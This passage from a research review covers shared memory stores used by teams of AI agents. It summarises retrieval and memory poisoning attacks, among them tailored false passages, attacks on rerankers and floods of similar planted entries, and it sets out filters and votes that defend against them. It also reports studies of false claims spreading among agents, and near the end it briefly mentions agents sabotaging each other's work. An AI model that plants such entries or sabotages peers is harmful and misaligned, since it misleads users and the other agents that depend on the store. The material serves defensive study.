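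Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, tested older attacks on Natural Questions using the model Llama3-8B, with and without a reranker trained only on harmless text. The reranker cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 72.6% to 34.8%. It cut the success rates of the two versions of the single-text attack from 85.8% to 3.0% and from 85.0% to 27.2%. Accuracy with no attack rose slightly.

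The rate for plain false passages, not tailored to the search, fell only from 37.0% to 27.6%. The reranker apparently removed most of the advantage attackers had gained by tailoring their texts to the search, but it was much less able to tell that a well-written passage was false. Yang, Liang and colleagues also built an attack on the reranker itself that changes about 1% of a text's characters, and they report that it works even with a single document.

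Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, put a filter with three checks between the search and the model. One check groups the results using a different embedding model and keeps the largest group. Another looks for text that seems assembled to match the query. The third asks a model whether a passage contradicts what the model learned in training, and by default it runs only when the other two disagree. The filter cut PoisonedRAG's success rates on three sets of questions from 67, 87 and 64% to 3, 14 and 4%. An attacker who knew about the filter and reworded the planted texts still succeeded on 32% of Natural Questions. Running the third check every time cut that to 15%, but added 16 to 19 seconds per query.

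Such a filter could wrongly discard B's trial from the blood-pressure file, because the trial is a lone result that disagrees with the majority and may also contradict what the model learned in training. The filter reduces this risk by keeping passages when the model's confidence is low or when there is evidence of a genuine update. But a store of new findings is useful when it contains things the model didn't learn in training.

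Checking entries as agents write them takes less computing time than checking search results, which has to be done for every query. *MEMSAD* (2026) reports that its check takes about 2 milliseconds per entry and runs only once. But the check happens before anyone knows which other entries will appear with the new one. *MemPoison* (2026) points out that some entries are harmless alone but harmful together, so a filter must either admit them or block legitimate information.

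Filters that look for unusual entries have another weakness. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) notes that an attacker can plant many similar false entries until they become the norm, which makes each one look less suspicious.

Filters made to catch prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in text that a model reads, work poorly against memory poisoning. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) tested four of them without retraining or adapting them. None combined a high detection rate with few false alarms, because a planted entry can look like legitimate content. There is also little research on protecting the store itself. Xu, Zhang and colleagues counted 42 works mainly about poisoning it and four mainly about defending it.

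### Reading passages separately and voting

When a model reads all its retrieved passages at once, one passage can discredit or drown out the others. RobustRAG, a defense that Munir and colleagues used for comparison, prevents this by having the model answer from each passage separately and then combining the answers.

Suppose a search returns ten passages, three of them planted, and each passage gets one vote. If all seven genuine passages give the right answer, it wins by seven votes to three. With five planted passages, the vote is tied and the outcome depends on how the system breaks ties, while with six, the false answer wins.

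In practice the margin is smaller, because a genuine passage can be relevant without containing the answer. Let g be the number of genuine passages that give the right answer and p the number of planted ones. If the planted passages all agree, the right answer wins outright only when

g > p

If only two of the seven genuine passages answer the question, three planted ones outvote them three to two. Here too, only the entries close to the question matter.

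Reading passages separately also fails when the answer depends on combining them, such as a trial's result and a report that its patients received the wrong dose. In a test on HotpotQA, Munir and colleagues found that a strict version of RobustRAG cut the attack's success rate to 1.0% but answered only 5.0% of questions correctly. They used a simplified implementation and describe this setting as the aggressive end of a trade-off, so looser settings would presumably answer more questions correctly.

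A vote over passages also favors whoever writes the most. If one writer wrote five of the ten passages, that writer gets five votes. Giving each writer one vote would solve this, unless one party runs several accounts.

### Detecting coordinated writes

An attacker who needs several entries near the same question may leave traces in the record of who wrote what and when. *MemShield*, by Deshmukh and Das, looks for these traces in each batch of entries that a search returns. It checks whether the entries share a writer, whether they arrived in a burst and whether they were written in similar contexts. It flags clearly coordinated batches without calling a language model, lets clean ones through and sends borderline ones to a model to judge.

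In tests covering 12 attacks and 48 combinations of models, search methods and datasets, the median share of attacks detected rose from 30% to 100%, with 67.8% fewer calls to the judge. The theoretical limit on the average rate of false alarms was about 8%. A judge that looked at entries one by one caught only 31% of them with Llama-3.1-70B and none with the smaller Mistral-7B.

Checking for coordination complements the vote over passages, which fails when many passages are planted. But attacks that plant only one text per question should leave much less of a pattern, because there are no other planted entries on that question to compare it with. The check also depends on an accurate record of who wrote each entry, and it could flag honest work. For example, if A read 20 trial reports in an hour and wrote an entry on each, the entries would share a writer, a time and a context.

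### Crowding without an attack

A's entries can keep B's trial out of the results even if every one of them is true. *Finding the Right Balance* (Brouillette, Kagabo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from HotpotQA. A question needed two articles, "1925 Birthday Honours" and "George V". The top five results were the Birthday Honours lists for 1925, 1915, 1924, 1926 and 1927. All five were genuine articles, but "George V" was not among them.

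Brouillette and colleagues added near-duplicates, copies with their sentences reordered, to pools of about 100 candidate passages while keeping the size of each pool fixed. The share of the required evidence that appeared in the top five passages fell from 79.0% with no added copies to 52.7% with the most. The effective number of distinct passages in the top five, a measure that discounts similar ones, dropped from 3.1 to 1.2.

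The test was deliberately harsh, because half of the copies came from passages that contained required evidence. Cutting documents into overlapping pieces, which repeats text in a more natural way, lowered coverage by at most 4.0 points across six datasets. Added copies did little harm on questions that needed only one piece of evidence, since another copy of the right passage still answers them.

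A search can counter crowding by choosing results one at a time and penalizing those that resemble earlier choices. The usual method, maximal marginal relevance, picks the entry m with the highest value of

λ cos(q, m) − (1 − λ) max cos(m, c)

where c ranges over the entries already chosen and λ sets the balance between relevance and variety. Suppose λ is 0.7 and the search has already chosen one of A's entries. A near-copy of it has a similarity of 0.90 to the question and 0.95 to the chosen entry, so it scores 0.345. B's trial has a similarity of 0.80 to the question and 0.60 to the chosen entry, so it scores 0.38 and takes the second place.

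With the most duplicates, this method kept coverage at 74.9%. With none, it replaced useful passages with less relevant ones, and the strongest setting tested lowered coverage by about 30 points. The method started to help once near-duplicates made up somewhere between 0.12% and 0.30% of the pairs of passages in a pool. In a pool of 100 passages, that is about 6 to 15 pairs, the number produced by four to six near-copies of a single passage. An agent that records the same finding after each of several sessions could easily produce that many.

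Brouillette and colleagues therefore suggest diversifying search results only when the effective number of distinct results is smaller than the number of pieces of evidence the question needs. On HotpotQA, this rule stayed within 0.7 points of ordinary search when there were few or no duplicates, and within 0.3 points of always diversifying when there were many. They took the number of pieces needed from the dataset's labels, but a working system would have to estimate it.

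For the doctor's question, the number should be at least two, because a fair answer needs the evidence on both sides. Diversification would then help B's trial appear in the results, but it would also help a lone false entry, because it favors entries that differ from the others, whether or not they are correct.

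## Do agents believe the more persuasive writer?

When a search returns both A's entry and B's trial, the reader still has to decide which to follow. In Li and colleagues' test, readers sometimes chose a false entry even with a true one beside it. The choice could depend on how closely an entry addresses the question, its tone, the name on it, how often it appears, and how much it resembles the reader's own writing.

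### Relevance and tone

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected web passages on disputed questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave a model one passage supporting "yes" and one supporting "no", and told it to answer only from the text. A passage's win rate is the share of these pairings in which the model's answer agreed with it. They then had another model change one feature of the passages at a time and measured the win rates again.

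Changes that make a text more credible to people, such as adding scientific references or sounding more confident, left the win rate about the same or lowered it. Adding an opening statement that the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially, though the statement contained no evidence. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) also found that relevant text was more persuasive, and the effect tended to be larger in larger models.

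Those models are now old, but Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, got similar results with three newer open models. They prepared a false fact for each of 1,142 questions and had a model rewrite each one in eight styles, including rumor, propaganda and satire. A relevant false passage lowered a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points. Irrelevant passages and empty filler typically lowered it by at most 6 points. No style changed the odds of an error by more than about a third.

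This seems to conflict with Korn's finding that a crafted passage misled GPT-5-mini much more often than a plain one, even when both reached the model. The reason may be that a crafted passage answers the exact question, while a change of style mostly alters the tone. If so, A only needs to anticipate what the doctor will ask, which a capable writer does anyway, and can win over readers without sounding confident.

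The people who run a store can't find out which entries a model finds persuasive by asking it. When Wan and colleagues had models rate how convincing single passages were, the ratings correlated only weakly with the passages' win rates.

### Authority and repetition

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested whether a source's name changes which fact a model accepts. They gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting facts about invented people, places and products. The facts were in plain tables, so style couldn't affect the result. The measure of preference is

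preference = P(A | sources shown) − P(A | no sources shown)

where P(A) is the probability that the model chooses version A.

The models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. They also favored newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. A person's academic title had only a weak effect.

Repetition overturned this ranking. When the same social media user's table appeared twice and a government agency's table once, all 13 models preferred the user's version. This shifted the preference by 30 points on average. Two tables from two users had a similar effect, at 34 points, but a single table that named both users as its sources shifted it by only 6. The models apparently responded to how often the text appeared, and hardly at all to how many sources it had.

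If A records the same finding after several sessions, it could therefore gain credibility as well as places in the search results. Putting authors' names on the entries wouldn't necessarily solve this, since repetition swayed the models in the experiment even though they could see that both tables came from the same user. Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore simple repetition weakened the effect but usually didn't restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues reduced the effect by up to 79% in one small model by combining such an instruction with extra training. Their models had at most 72 billion parameters and had to choose an answer without reasoning first, so current agents may do better.

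Familiar names can also influence which sources agents choose. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) had models choose articles from a news aggregator, with the outlets' names either shown or hidden. Showing the names substantially changed the models' choices, and telling the models to avoid bias did little to reduce the effect. An agent's name, or the name of the model it runs on, might have a similar effect in a shared store, but neither study tested this.

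### A taste for machine-written text

*AI-AI Bias* (2024) reported that language models tend to choose machine-written descriptions of products and papers over human-written ones. In a larger version published in 2025, five models wrote descriptions, and the same five chose between each description and a human-written alternative. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77 to 95% of the time, compared with 36% for people.

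Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, used these data to test whether models also favor their own text. Let y be the share of trials in which model j chose text by model i over the human's. Then

y = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + γ[i = j] + error

where μ is the overall level, aᵢ is how attractive writer i's text is to every reader, and bⱼ is how much reader j likes machine-written text in general. The last term, γ, applies only when a model judges its own text. Żatuchin estimated γ at 1.9 percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance. A true effect of 5 points would almost certainly have shown up. He runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, so he has a commercial interest in the answer, but anyone can recompute his figures from the public counts. The five models all date from 2024 or earlier.

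Becker and colleagues' data on newer models support the same conclusion. The table shows how many percentage points each reader's accuracy fell on a commonsense reasoning test after it read false passages by each writer.

| Reader | Text by Llama-3.3 | Text by GLM-4.7 | Text by GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 | 16.8 | 32.5 | 33.2 |
| GLM-4.7 | 29.3 | 49.9 | 50.3 |
| GPT-OSS | 23.6 | 49.0 | 50.0 |

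On average, readers lost 2.6 points more to text by their own model than to text by the others, but about 21 points more to text by GLM-4.7 or GPT-OSS than to text by Llama-3.3. All three readers lost the most to GLM-4.7 and GPT-OSS. The table doesn't show why those two models' passages worked better. They may have stated the wrong answer more clearly.

The preference for machine-written text also depends on the material. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) had 13 models choose between literary passages by people and by AI. Without labels, they chose the AI passage 49.4% of the time. When it was falsely labeled as human-written, they chose it 64.1% of the time.

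### Models as judges of their own answers

Any preference models have for their own output matters most when a model acts as a judge, for instance by deciding which entries to promote. Early studies found that judges often preferred their own answers. That preference is reasonable if their answers are better, which *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) tested on questions with checkable answers. Stronger models showed more self-preference, and much of it was justified because their answers were right. Harmful self-preference, where a judge favors its own wrong answer, remained mainly on problems the judge was bad at.

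Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that even this overstates the bias, because a judge that can't solve a problem may be guessing. They looked at cases where the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior, and replaced it with a similarly poor answer from another model. If the judge prefers the replacement just as often, it isn't favoring itself. The bias is the difference:

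bias = P(judge picks its own poor answer) − P(judge picks another model's poor answer)

On average, this comparison explained about 90% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured, and about half of the earlier findings lost statistical significance. But on one set of open-ended questions, Gemma-2-9B chose its own inferior answers 43.5% of the time, and 22.9 percentage points of that remained after the correction.

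So if a store uses A's model to approve entries, the model's preference for its own prose is probably a minor risk. Errors that the writer and the judge share seem more dangerous. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024) found that models favored passages written by a language model over retrieved ones, even when the generated passage was wrong and the retrieved one was right. Żatuchin's analysis of that study gives a much larger own-model effect, 14.8 points. He points out that a model's own passage in that study restates what the model already believes, so agreement in belief could explain the result just as well as a preference for its own prose.

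### Search models that favor machine-written text

A search model that ranks machine-written text higher can also affect which entries a reader sees. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 search models on 14 datasets that pair human-written passages with machine-written versions intended to have the same meaning. Models trained on labeled examples of relevant passages ranked the machine-written versions higher in nearly every test. Results for general-purpose and unsupervised models were mixed.

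Huang and colleagues then gave three unsupervised models the same kind of training. They scored each model from −1, when the top five results were all machine-written, to +1, when they were all human-written. Contriever's score fell from 0.280 to 0.012 on one dataset. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) also found that this training shifts rankings toward machine-written text.

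Search models probably favor machine-written passages because of how they are trained. In the training data, passages labeled as relevant tend to have more predictable wording than the rest, so a model can learn to treat predictable wording as a sign of relevance, and machine-written passages have it too. Huang and colleagues reduced this bias by balancing the training examples or by removing the component of the embeddings that corresponds to it.

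In a store that only agents write to, a preference for machine-written text doesn't favor one agent over another. That preference would matter if the doctor personally wrote a note to correct A. A search model that ranks smooth prose higher could favor whichever agent writes most smoothly, but the correlations between predictable wording and search scores were tiny, at most 0.03 in absolute value.

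### How a strong writer gains an advantage

None of these features depends on whether an entry is true. Agent A can match the doctor's questions closely, restate its findings and write text that many models accept. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) found that larger models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were better than smaller ones at shifting a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, toward a claim. In a mixed team, the best writer's readers are often weaker models, which are less able to catch its mistakes.

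If A and B are equally likely to be right about a particular trial, agents will probably still believe A's version more often. B's best response would be to copy A's methods by writing entries that directly answer the likely questions. That would help B's version compete, but the same methods help a false entry just as much.

### The lying scout

In August 2026, Anthropic published a test of how well Claude models cope with an unreliable source. A listener makes 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it can't observe. It relies on four scripted scouts that each report some of the facts, such as a route's speed. One scout lies at a fixed rate about facts that affect the decisions. The listener gets no warning that any source might be unreliable, but the scouts' reports overlap, so a lie eventually contradicts an honest report.

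Anthropic compared the models with two simple policies, one that averages all the reports and one that excludes the liar as soon as contradictions with two other scouts identify it. As the scout lied more often, the Sonnet models' routing accuracy fell to about 0.62, while Mythos 5's stayed near 0.85. Newer models generally closed more of the gap between trusting every scout and knowing exactly which ones to trust.

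### The hidden fact

Anthropic's other experiment tests whether a group will listen to a member who knows something the rest don't. Four agents choose between two options, such as two investments or two properties. The facts they all share favor the worse option, but individual agents hold private facts that should lead the group to choose the better one. The agents discuss the options and then vote.

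Anthropic ran 400 episodes for each model. The better option won a majority in about 85% of episodes with groups running on Mythos 5, and in 17 to 36% with groups running on the other models. Four agents voting at random would produce such a majority 31% of the time (5 of 16 possible vote combinations), so discussion helped little or did harm for most models. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time, so the models could weigh the evidence once they had it, but the groups failed to pool it. Human groups fail similarly when members don't mention what only they know, or don't press the point once a consensus has formed.

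B, the only agent to have found the negative trial, is in this position in the blood-pressure file.

### Why more scepticism doesn't solve both problems

The listener trusts a lone source too much, while the group trusts one too little. If we told every agent to accept a claim only when at least two others confirmed it, the listener would stop believing the liar, but the group would also ignore the member with the decisive fact. Telling them to be more trusting would have the opposite effects.

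How much trust a lone claim deserves depends on whether others could have confirmed it. Suppose B reports a trial and none of the other four agents mentions it. If each of them had a 50% chance of reporting a real trial, the chance that all four would miss it is 0.5⁴, or about 6%, so their silence is strong evidence against B's report. If each had only a 5% chance, because they were reading other journals, the chance is 0.95⁴, or about 81%, so their silence is very weak evidence. (This assumes that the agents search independently and that nobody would confirm a false report.) In the scout test the reports overlap, so a contradiction is informative, but in the group test the decisive facts are private, so the other agents can't confirm them.

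Better readers can improve on both tests at once, as Mythos 5 did. In some settings, a warning can also help while doing little harm. Becker and colleagues added one sentence saying that the extra information might be unreliable. When all three agents in a debate had read a false passage, the warning raised accuracy by up to 18 points if the group decided by vote. When the passages were true, it did not significantly reduce accuracy. But the agents could often answer those questions without the passage, so doubting a true one did little harm, whereas an agent that doubts B's trial has nothing to replace it with.

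### How a false claim spreads

A single unreliable writer can also lead its readers to repeat a false claim in their own writing. Ju, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities*, trained an agent to back up its statements with evidence, then altered its parameters so that it gave a false fact as true. It had no instruction to deceive anyone. As a group chat went on, other agents increasingly adopted the false fact. Some agents stored the chat and searched it after the conversation ended, and the false fact still affected their answers.

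In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this with a shared store. One agent promoted a false claim to five honest ones, and the experiment covered 540 claims. In each of ten rounds, every agent searched a simulated web, read messages from its neighbors, consulted its private memory and decided whether to accept the claim. Honest agents that accepted it published a supporting article, which the others could then find.

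| Model of the honest agents | Accepted when simply asked | Accepted after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2% | 35.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.6% | 39.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6% | 50.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2% | 88.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 94.5% |

The figures after ten rounds are averages over three ways of connecting the agents. Across four Qwen models, even claims that Yu and colleagues classed as impossible reached 82.4% acceptance. The test was hard in one respect, though, because every claim was about something that doesn't exist and the researchers made sure that the original web pages never mentioned it. A reader who searched would find support for the claim and no direct denial. Something similar happened on the real web in 2026, when paid services published articles promoting a smart wristband that didn't exist, and several AI assistants recommended it.

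In tests with two small models, stopping the dishonest agent after five rounds changed acceptance by less than one percentage point at every level of plausibility. Its articles and the other agents' memories remained. In a separate comparison that started from 84.4% acceptance, reminding agents to think independently lowered acceptance to 79.7%, adding articles that refuted the claim lowered it to 57.1%, and sending a correction directly to every honest agent lowered it to 27.8%. The direct message may have worked better because a correction in the store has to compete with other articles in each search. So an agent that finds an error in the blood-pressure file should probably notify the file's readers as well as add an entry.

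These results don't show that the dishonest agent was especially persuasive. An agent using the small model Qwen3-8B could also spread false claims among agents using other models, including larger ones. Becker and colleagues studied persuasion more directly in debates where one of three agents had read a false passage. When an uninformed agent disagreed with the misinformed one, it was no more likely to adopt that agent's answer than it was with any other agent it disagreed with. The error spread because the misinformed agent disagreed more often and sometimes spoke last.

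So a writer can win by persistence, even if its prose is ordinary. Repeated dissent also helps a writer who is right, and B might have to bring up its trial several times before the group takes notice.

### Is the persuasive writer usually right?

Agents arguably should often believe the more persuasive writer, because good evidence makes an argument persuasive. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) supports this for debates in which two models argue for opposite answers before a judge. Debaters arguing for the correct answer had an advantage, which grew as the debaters became more persuasive. Judges were also more accurate when the debaters were more skilled.

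In another version of the same experiments, a single adviser argued for either the right or the wrong answer, and judges were less accurate when the adviser was more skilled. Optimizing advisers for persuasiveness helped those arguing for wrong answers more than those arguing for right ones. Persuasive skill made judges more accurate only when an equally skilled adviser argued the other side.

An honest agent can also mislead readers. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argued more persuasively for positions that matched their beliefs, although arguing against their beliefs could produce more elaborate and higher-quality arguments. If A believes its mistake about the two trials, its wrong entries may be as convincing as its correct ones.

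Still, the reply is right about the average case. Suppose A answers yes-or-no questions correctly 95% of the time and B 80%, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 23% of questions, and A is right in about 83% of those disagreements. A reader who knows nothing else should follow A. But in the other 17%, the file needs B's entries to correct A's, which look the same as when A is right. If the doctor's search returns both A's conclusion and B's trial, the doctor's agent is roughly in the position of a debate judge. If it returns only A's entries, the agent has a single skilled adviser, and A's skill makes a wrong answer harder to spot.

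## Does it pay to write first or to write last?

Timing can matter as much as wording, but whether early or late entries have the advantage depends on how the store handles conflicting entries. If each save replaces the one before it, the last writer wins. If the store keeps every entry, other agents have more time to cite and build on the early ones. If the store closes a question once it has an accepted answer, as happened with solved problems in a group of research agents at Google DeepMind, only the first accepted answer counts.

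A fast writer does well under all three rules. Suppose A and B disagree about a page, and A saves its version six times as often as B, at random moments. If the last save wins, a reader will find A's version about 86% of the time (6/7). If the first accepted answer closes the question and A works six times as fast, A will almost always answer first, and B's answer won't count however good it is.

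### When the last save wins

Last-write-wins is the simplest rule, but it can delete work nobody meant to remove. Suppose the blood-pressure file has a summary page, now at version 7, that lists three trials.

1. A and B both read version 7.
2. B adds its negative trial and saves the page as version 8.
3. A, still working from version 7, adds a different trial and saves the page as version 9.

Version 9 contains the three original trials and A's, but not B's. This is called a lost update. A never saw B's trial, and neither agent gets an error message.

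Agents are prone to this because they take so long to write. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, models each operation as a read, a period of generation that lasts seconds or minutes, and a write. He defines four kinds of error formally and gives machine-checked proofs that his detectors match the definitions. The most basic is stale generation, in which agent i bases its write on a value that agent j has changed in the meantime:

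read time of i < write time of j < write time of i

Khan also reproduced lost updates in existing software. In Letta, a memory system that lets several agents share a block of text, he asked four agents to each add a step to a common plan at the same time. Over six rounds, 18 of the 24 additions vanished, so on average one survived per round. In deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, a to-do list disappeared at the end of a run because a later step overwrote it with an empty value, so under this rule a writer can replace others' work without adding anything.

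### Checking the version

A version check prevents the lost update. With each save, an agent must include the number of the version it worked from, and the store accepts the save only if that version is still current. In the example, the store rejects A's save because A worked from version 7 and the page is now at version 8. A then reads version 8, adds its trial and saves version 9 with all five trials.

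Checking only the page that an agent writes to can miss a problem elsewhere. In *S-Bus*, Khan (2026) describes two agents that write code based on a shared description of a database while a third agent changes that description. The two agents save to their own pages, so a check on those pages would find nothing wrong. S-Bus logs what each agent reads and rejects a save if any of those pages has changed since. Khan tested it and two established databases under heavy contention. Together, the three systems rejected 427,308 saves, and Khan found no conflicting save that got through.

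The version number should come from the software's record of what the agent read. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested version checks on agents that manage computer systems. When the check relied on the number the model reported, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, compared with none when it used the software's record. Some models often reported the wrong number, which sometimes matched the new version. If A reported "8" by mistake, the store would accept its save and B's trial would be lost despite the check.

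Version checks also reject a lot of harmless work. In scripted tests, they blocked an action after 80% of the changes that didn't affect its safety. A check of the specific facts that the action depended on blocked none of these, but it missed all five hazards that its rules didn't cover. Listing those facts in advance would be even harder for a page of prose.

The check lets A see B's change but doesn't require A to keep it. A can read version 8, delete B's trial and save version 9. B can then restore the trial, A can delete it again, and so on, which is why Wikipedia limits how often an editor may revert a page.

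Keeping everyone's text doesn't settle the disagreement either. Khan had agents write a single page together. With the check switched on, all of the results contained contradictions, compared with 85.6% under last-write-wins, presumably because overwriting removed one side of some contradictions.

### Why the check favors fast writers

A save succeeds only if nobody else saves the page between the agent's read and its write. If that takes time T and the other agents save at random at an average rate λ, then

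P(success) = e^(−λT)

Suppose the others save once a minute on average. If A needs 20 seconds, it succeeds on 72% of its attempts. If B needs three minutes, it succeeds on 5%, so it will need about 20 attempts, or an hour of work, to save one change. B may be slower because it checks its sources more carefully, in which case that care makes each attempt more likely to fail.

Computer scientists call this starvation. *Achieving Starvation-Freedom in Multi-Version Transactional Memory Systems* (2017) describes a remedy that gives each operation a priority and, when two conflict, aborts the one with lower priority. Every operation that keeps retrying eventually succeeds, but a slow one with high priority can force many others to restart.

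Retries also use many tokens, because the agent has to generate its text again. In a test with up to 16 competing agents, Khan found that each rejection used about as many tokens as one full generation. In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran ten tasks in which agents competed for the same resources. Rejecting and redoing conflicting work used 1.83 times as many tokens as running the agents one at a time and was slightly slower.

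CoAgent instead notifies an agent when someone changes what it has read, and lets the agent decide which steps to redo. Compared with running the agents one at a time, it was 1.4 times as fast, and its rate of correct results differed by no more than 5%. This should help a slow writer like B, which could add its trial to the new version without repeating its research. But it depends on the agent's judgment, and in 5% of test runs one inexpensive model misjudged whether a change was relevant.

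### How two early entries can settle a question

In a store that keeps everything, B's trial can't vanish, but a few early entries can still determine what everyone concludes. In 1992, the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described how this can happen even if everyone reasons sensibly, and called it an informational cascade.

Suppose agents judge one after another whether the drug works, and "yes" and "no" are equally likely at the start. Each agent has private evidence that points to the right answer 70% of the time. It can see the earlier agents' conclusions but not their evidence.

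The first agent follows its own evidence. If the second agent's evidence points the other way, the two pieces cancel out, and we can assume that it sticks with its own. The first two entries therefore reveal what evidence their writers had. Now suppose both are "yes" and the third agent's evidence points to "no". The odds in favor of "yes" are

(0.7/0.3)² × (0.3/0.7) = 7/3

or a probability of 70%, so the third agent writes "yes" as well. It would have written "yes" whatever its evidence was, so the fourth agent learns nothing from its entry and faces the same choice. So does every agent after that.

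If the first two agents disagree, their entries cancel out and the third agent starts afresh. For each fresh pair, the chance that both are right is 0.7² = 0.49, and the chance that both are wrong is 0.3² = 0.09. A split only postpones the outcome, so the chance that the group settles on the wrong answer is

0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.09 / 0.58 ≈ 15.5%

This figure stays the same however many agents come later. It rises to 24.7% if agents choose at random when the evidence is tied, instead of following their own evidence. The file also looks far more reliable than it is, because 50 matching entries may rest on the evidence of two agents.

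The agents can avoid a cascade if each records a private judgment before reading the store, so that every entry adds independent evidence. With 25 agents, the majority would then be wrong less than 2% of the time. A team of five benefits much less, because its majority would still be wrong 16% of the time, compared with 18% if the agents write in turn. But the doctor might see a three-to-two vote instead of the five-to-zero vote a cascade would have produced, and would know that the question was still open.

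Cascades also depend on agents recording only their conclusions. If the third agent had written down its evidence, later agents could have taken it into account. So B should record its trial even if the earlier entries have persuaded it that the drug works. The main drawback of private judgments is that agents repeat some of each other's work, which a shared store is supposed to prevent.

### Herding among language models

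The song experiment in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* shows how much early choices can matter. Each agent saw 48 titles, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each of 13 models, some groups of 720 agents saw how many recommendations each song already had, and others also saw the songs ranked by that number. A separate group of 1,440 agents chose without seeing the counts or the ranking, which measured each song's own appeal.

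When agents saw the ranking, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than the song's own appeal did for all 13 models. When agents saw only the numbers, this was true for 12 of the 13. When agents chose independently, two random halves of the group produced almost the same results, which supports collecting private judgments first.

People in an earlier version of the experiment also followed the crowd, but in 15 of 16 groups their later choices moved back toward the more appealing songs. The language models showed no consistent correction. More capable models generally herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level, so current models may do better. The agents saw only numbers, without reasons, and the task had no correct answer. A store that displays votes or citation counts gives its readers a similar signal, although they can usually read the entries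 as well.

### Speaking first in a debate

Going first also helps when agents exchange arguments. Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, had one strong model debate two copies of a weaker one. The agents spoke in a fixed order for four rounds and then decided by majority. When the two sides had started with different answers and one of those answers won, the strong model's answer won 79.8% of the time if that model spoke first and 58.8% if it spoke last. The order affected accuracy much less. The group's accuracy was 68.8% with the strong model first and 66.4% with it last, compared with 62.3% for the strong model alone.

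A model that speaks late can recover some of its influence by being less agreeable. When the researchers prompted the strong model to behave this way, its influence when it spoke last rose by 9.6 percentage points and accuracy by 1.6 points. When they also made the weaker models more agreeable, the strong model gained more influence but accuracy fell slightly, probably because the group lost some useful objections.

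Other debates show an advantage for the first speaker, though it doesn't always last. In the hostile debates in *Beyond Inefficiency* (2026), the agent that spoke first won more often than chance with every model tested. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tried all six speaking orders for a Republican, a Democratic and a neutral agent. All three leaned further right in the early rounds when the Republican spoke first, and further left when the Democrat did. By the closing remarks, it made little difference whether a partisan or the neutral agent had opened.

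The advantage may come mostly from reaching agents before they have made up their minds. In Xu, Hooi and Qiao's debates, only the first speaker answered without reading anyone else's argument. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) found that agents ended a debate with the answer they started with in 92 to 97% of cases. If agents keep their first answer this often, it matters a lot whether they form it before or after reading the store.

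The order of text within a single prompt can have the opposite effect. Xu and colleagues cite a 2026 study that rearranged independently written opinions in a debating agent's prompt and found that later ones had more influence. So an agent might benefit from writing first and having its entry appear last in the search results. Writers usually don't control that order, and a store could shuffle the results so that no writer consistently benefits from it.

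### Stale entries

An early entry can keep its influence even after someone has corrected it, because an agent that has read a value normally keeps using it until it reads the store again. Lyu and colleagues recorded an example on a live computer cluster. One agent had to repair three services running a faulty software version, and another had to make a test copy of one of them. The second agent looked up the version about four seconds before the repair, so its copy used the faulty one. The copy was not on the first agent's list of repairs, because the agent had drawn up the list before the copy existed. Both agents reported success. They never wrote to the same object, so giving each agent its own pages would not have prevented the error.

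Nobody knows how often this happens in real use. Khan ran six scenarios based on public example programs, 100 times each. Stale generation occurred in 90 of the 100 runs of the scenario where agents read and updated a common workspace, and never in the other five scenarios, where they had no shared data to revise. A stale value doesn't always change an agent's decision. The share of flagged mismatches that did ranged from none to all, depending on the agent's role.

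New readers can pick up stale entries too. Margalit and colleagues point out that stores that only add entries often have no way to mark an entry as superseded, so a search can return both the old and new versions with no principled way to choose between them.

Rules for replacing old entries help only if they also cover the work other agents have based on those entries. If A withdraws its mistaken claim about the two trials, entries by C and D that relied on it may stay in the file. Khan tested this in 120 sessions where a supervising agent withdrew a plan that other agents had already used. Without tracking, work based on the withdrawn plan survived. When the software recorded which earlier writes each agent had relied on and cancelled the dependent work, none survived in any of the 120 sessions.

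## What happens when agents run a shared record without rules for disputes?

A version check shows an agent that someone else has changed a page but doesn't determine whose version should stay, so a group needs another method for deciding. In 2026, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each published an experiment in which the agents had no such method. False proofs filled almost half the places in a shared library in Google DeepMind's experiment, and agents with incompatible instructions sabotaged each other's work in Anthropic's.

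### One hundred agents and 71 problems

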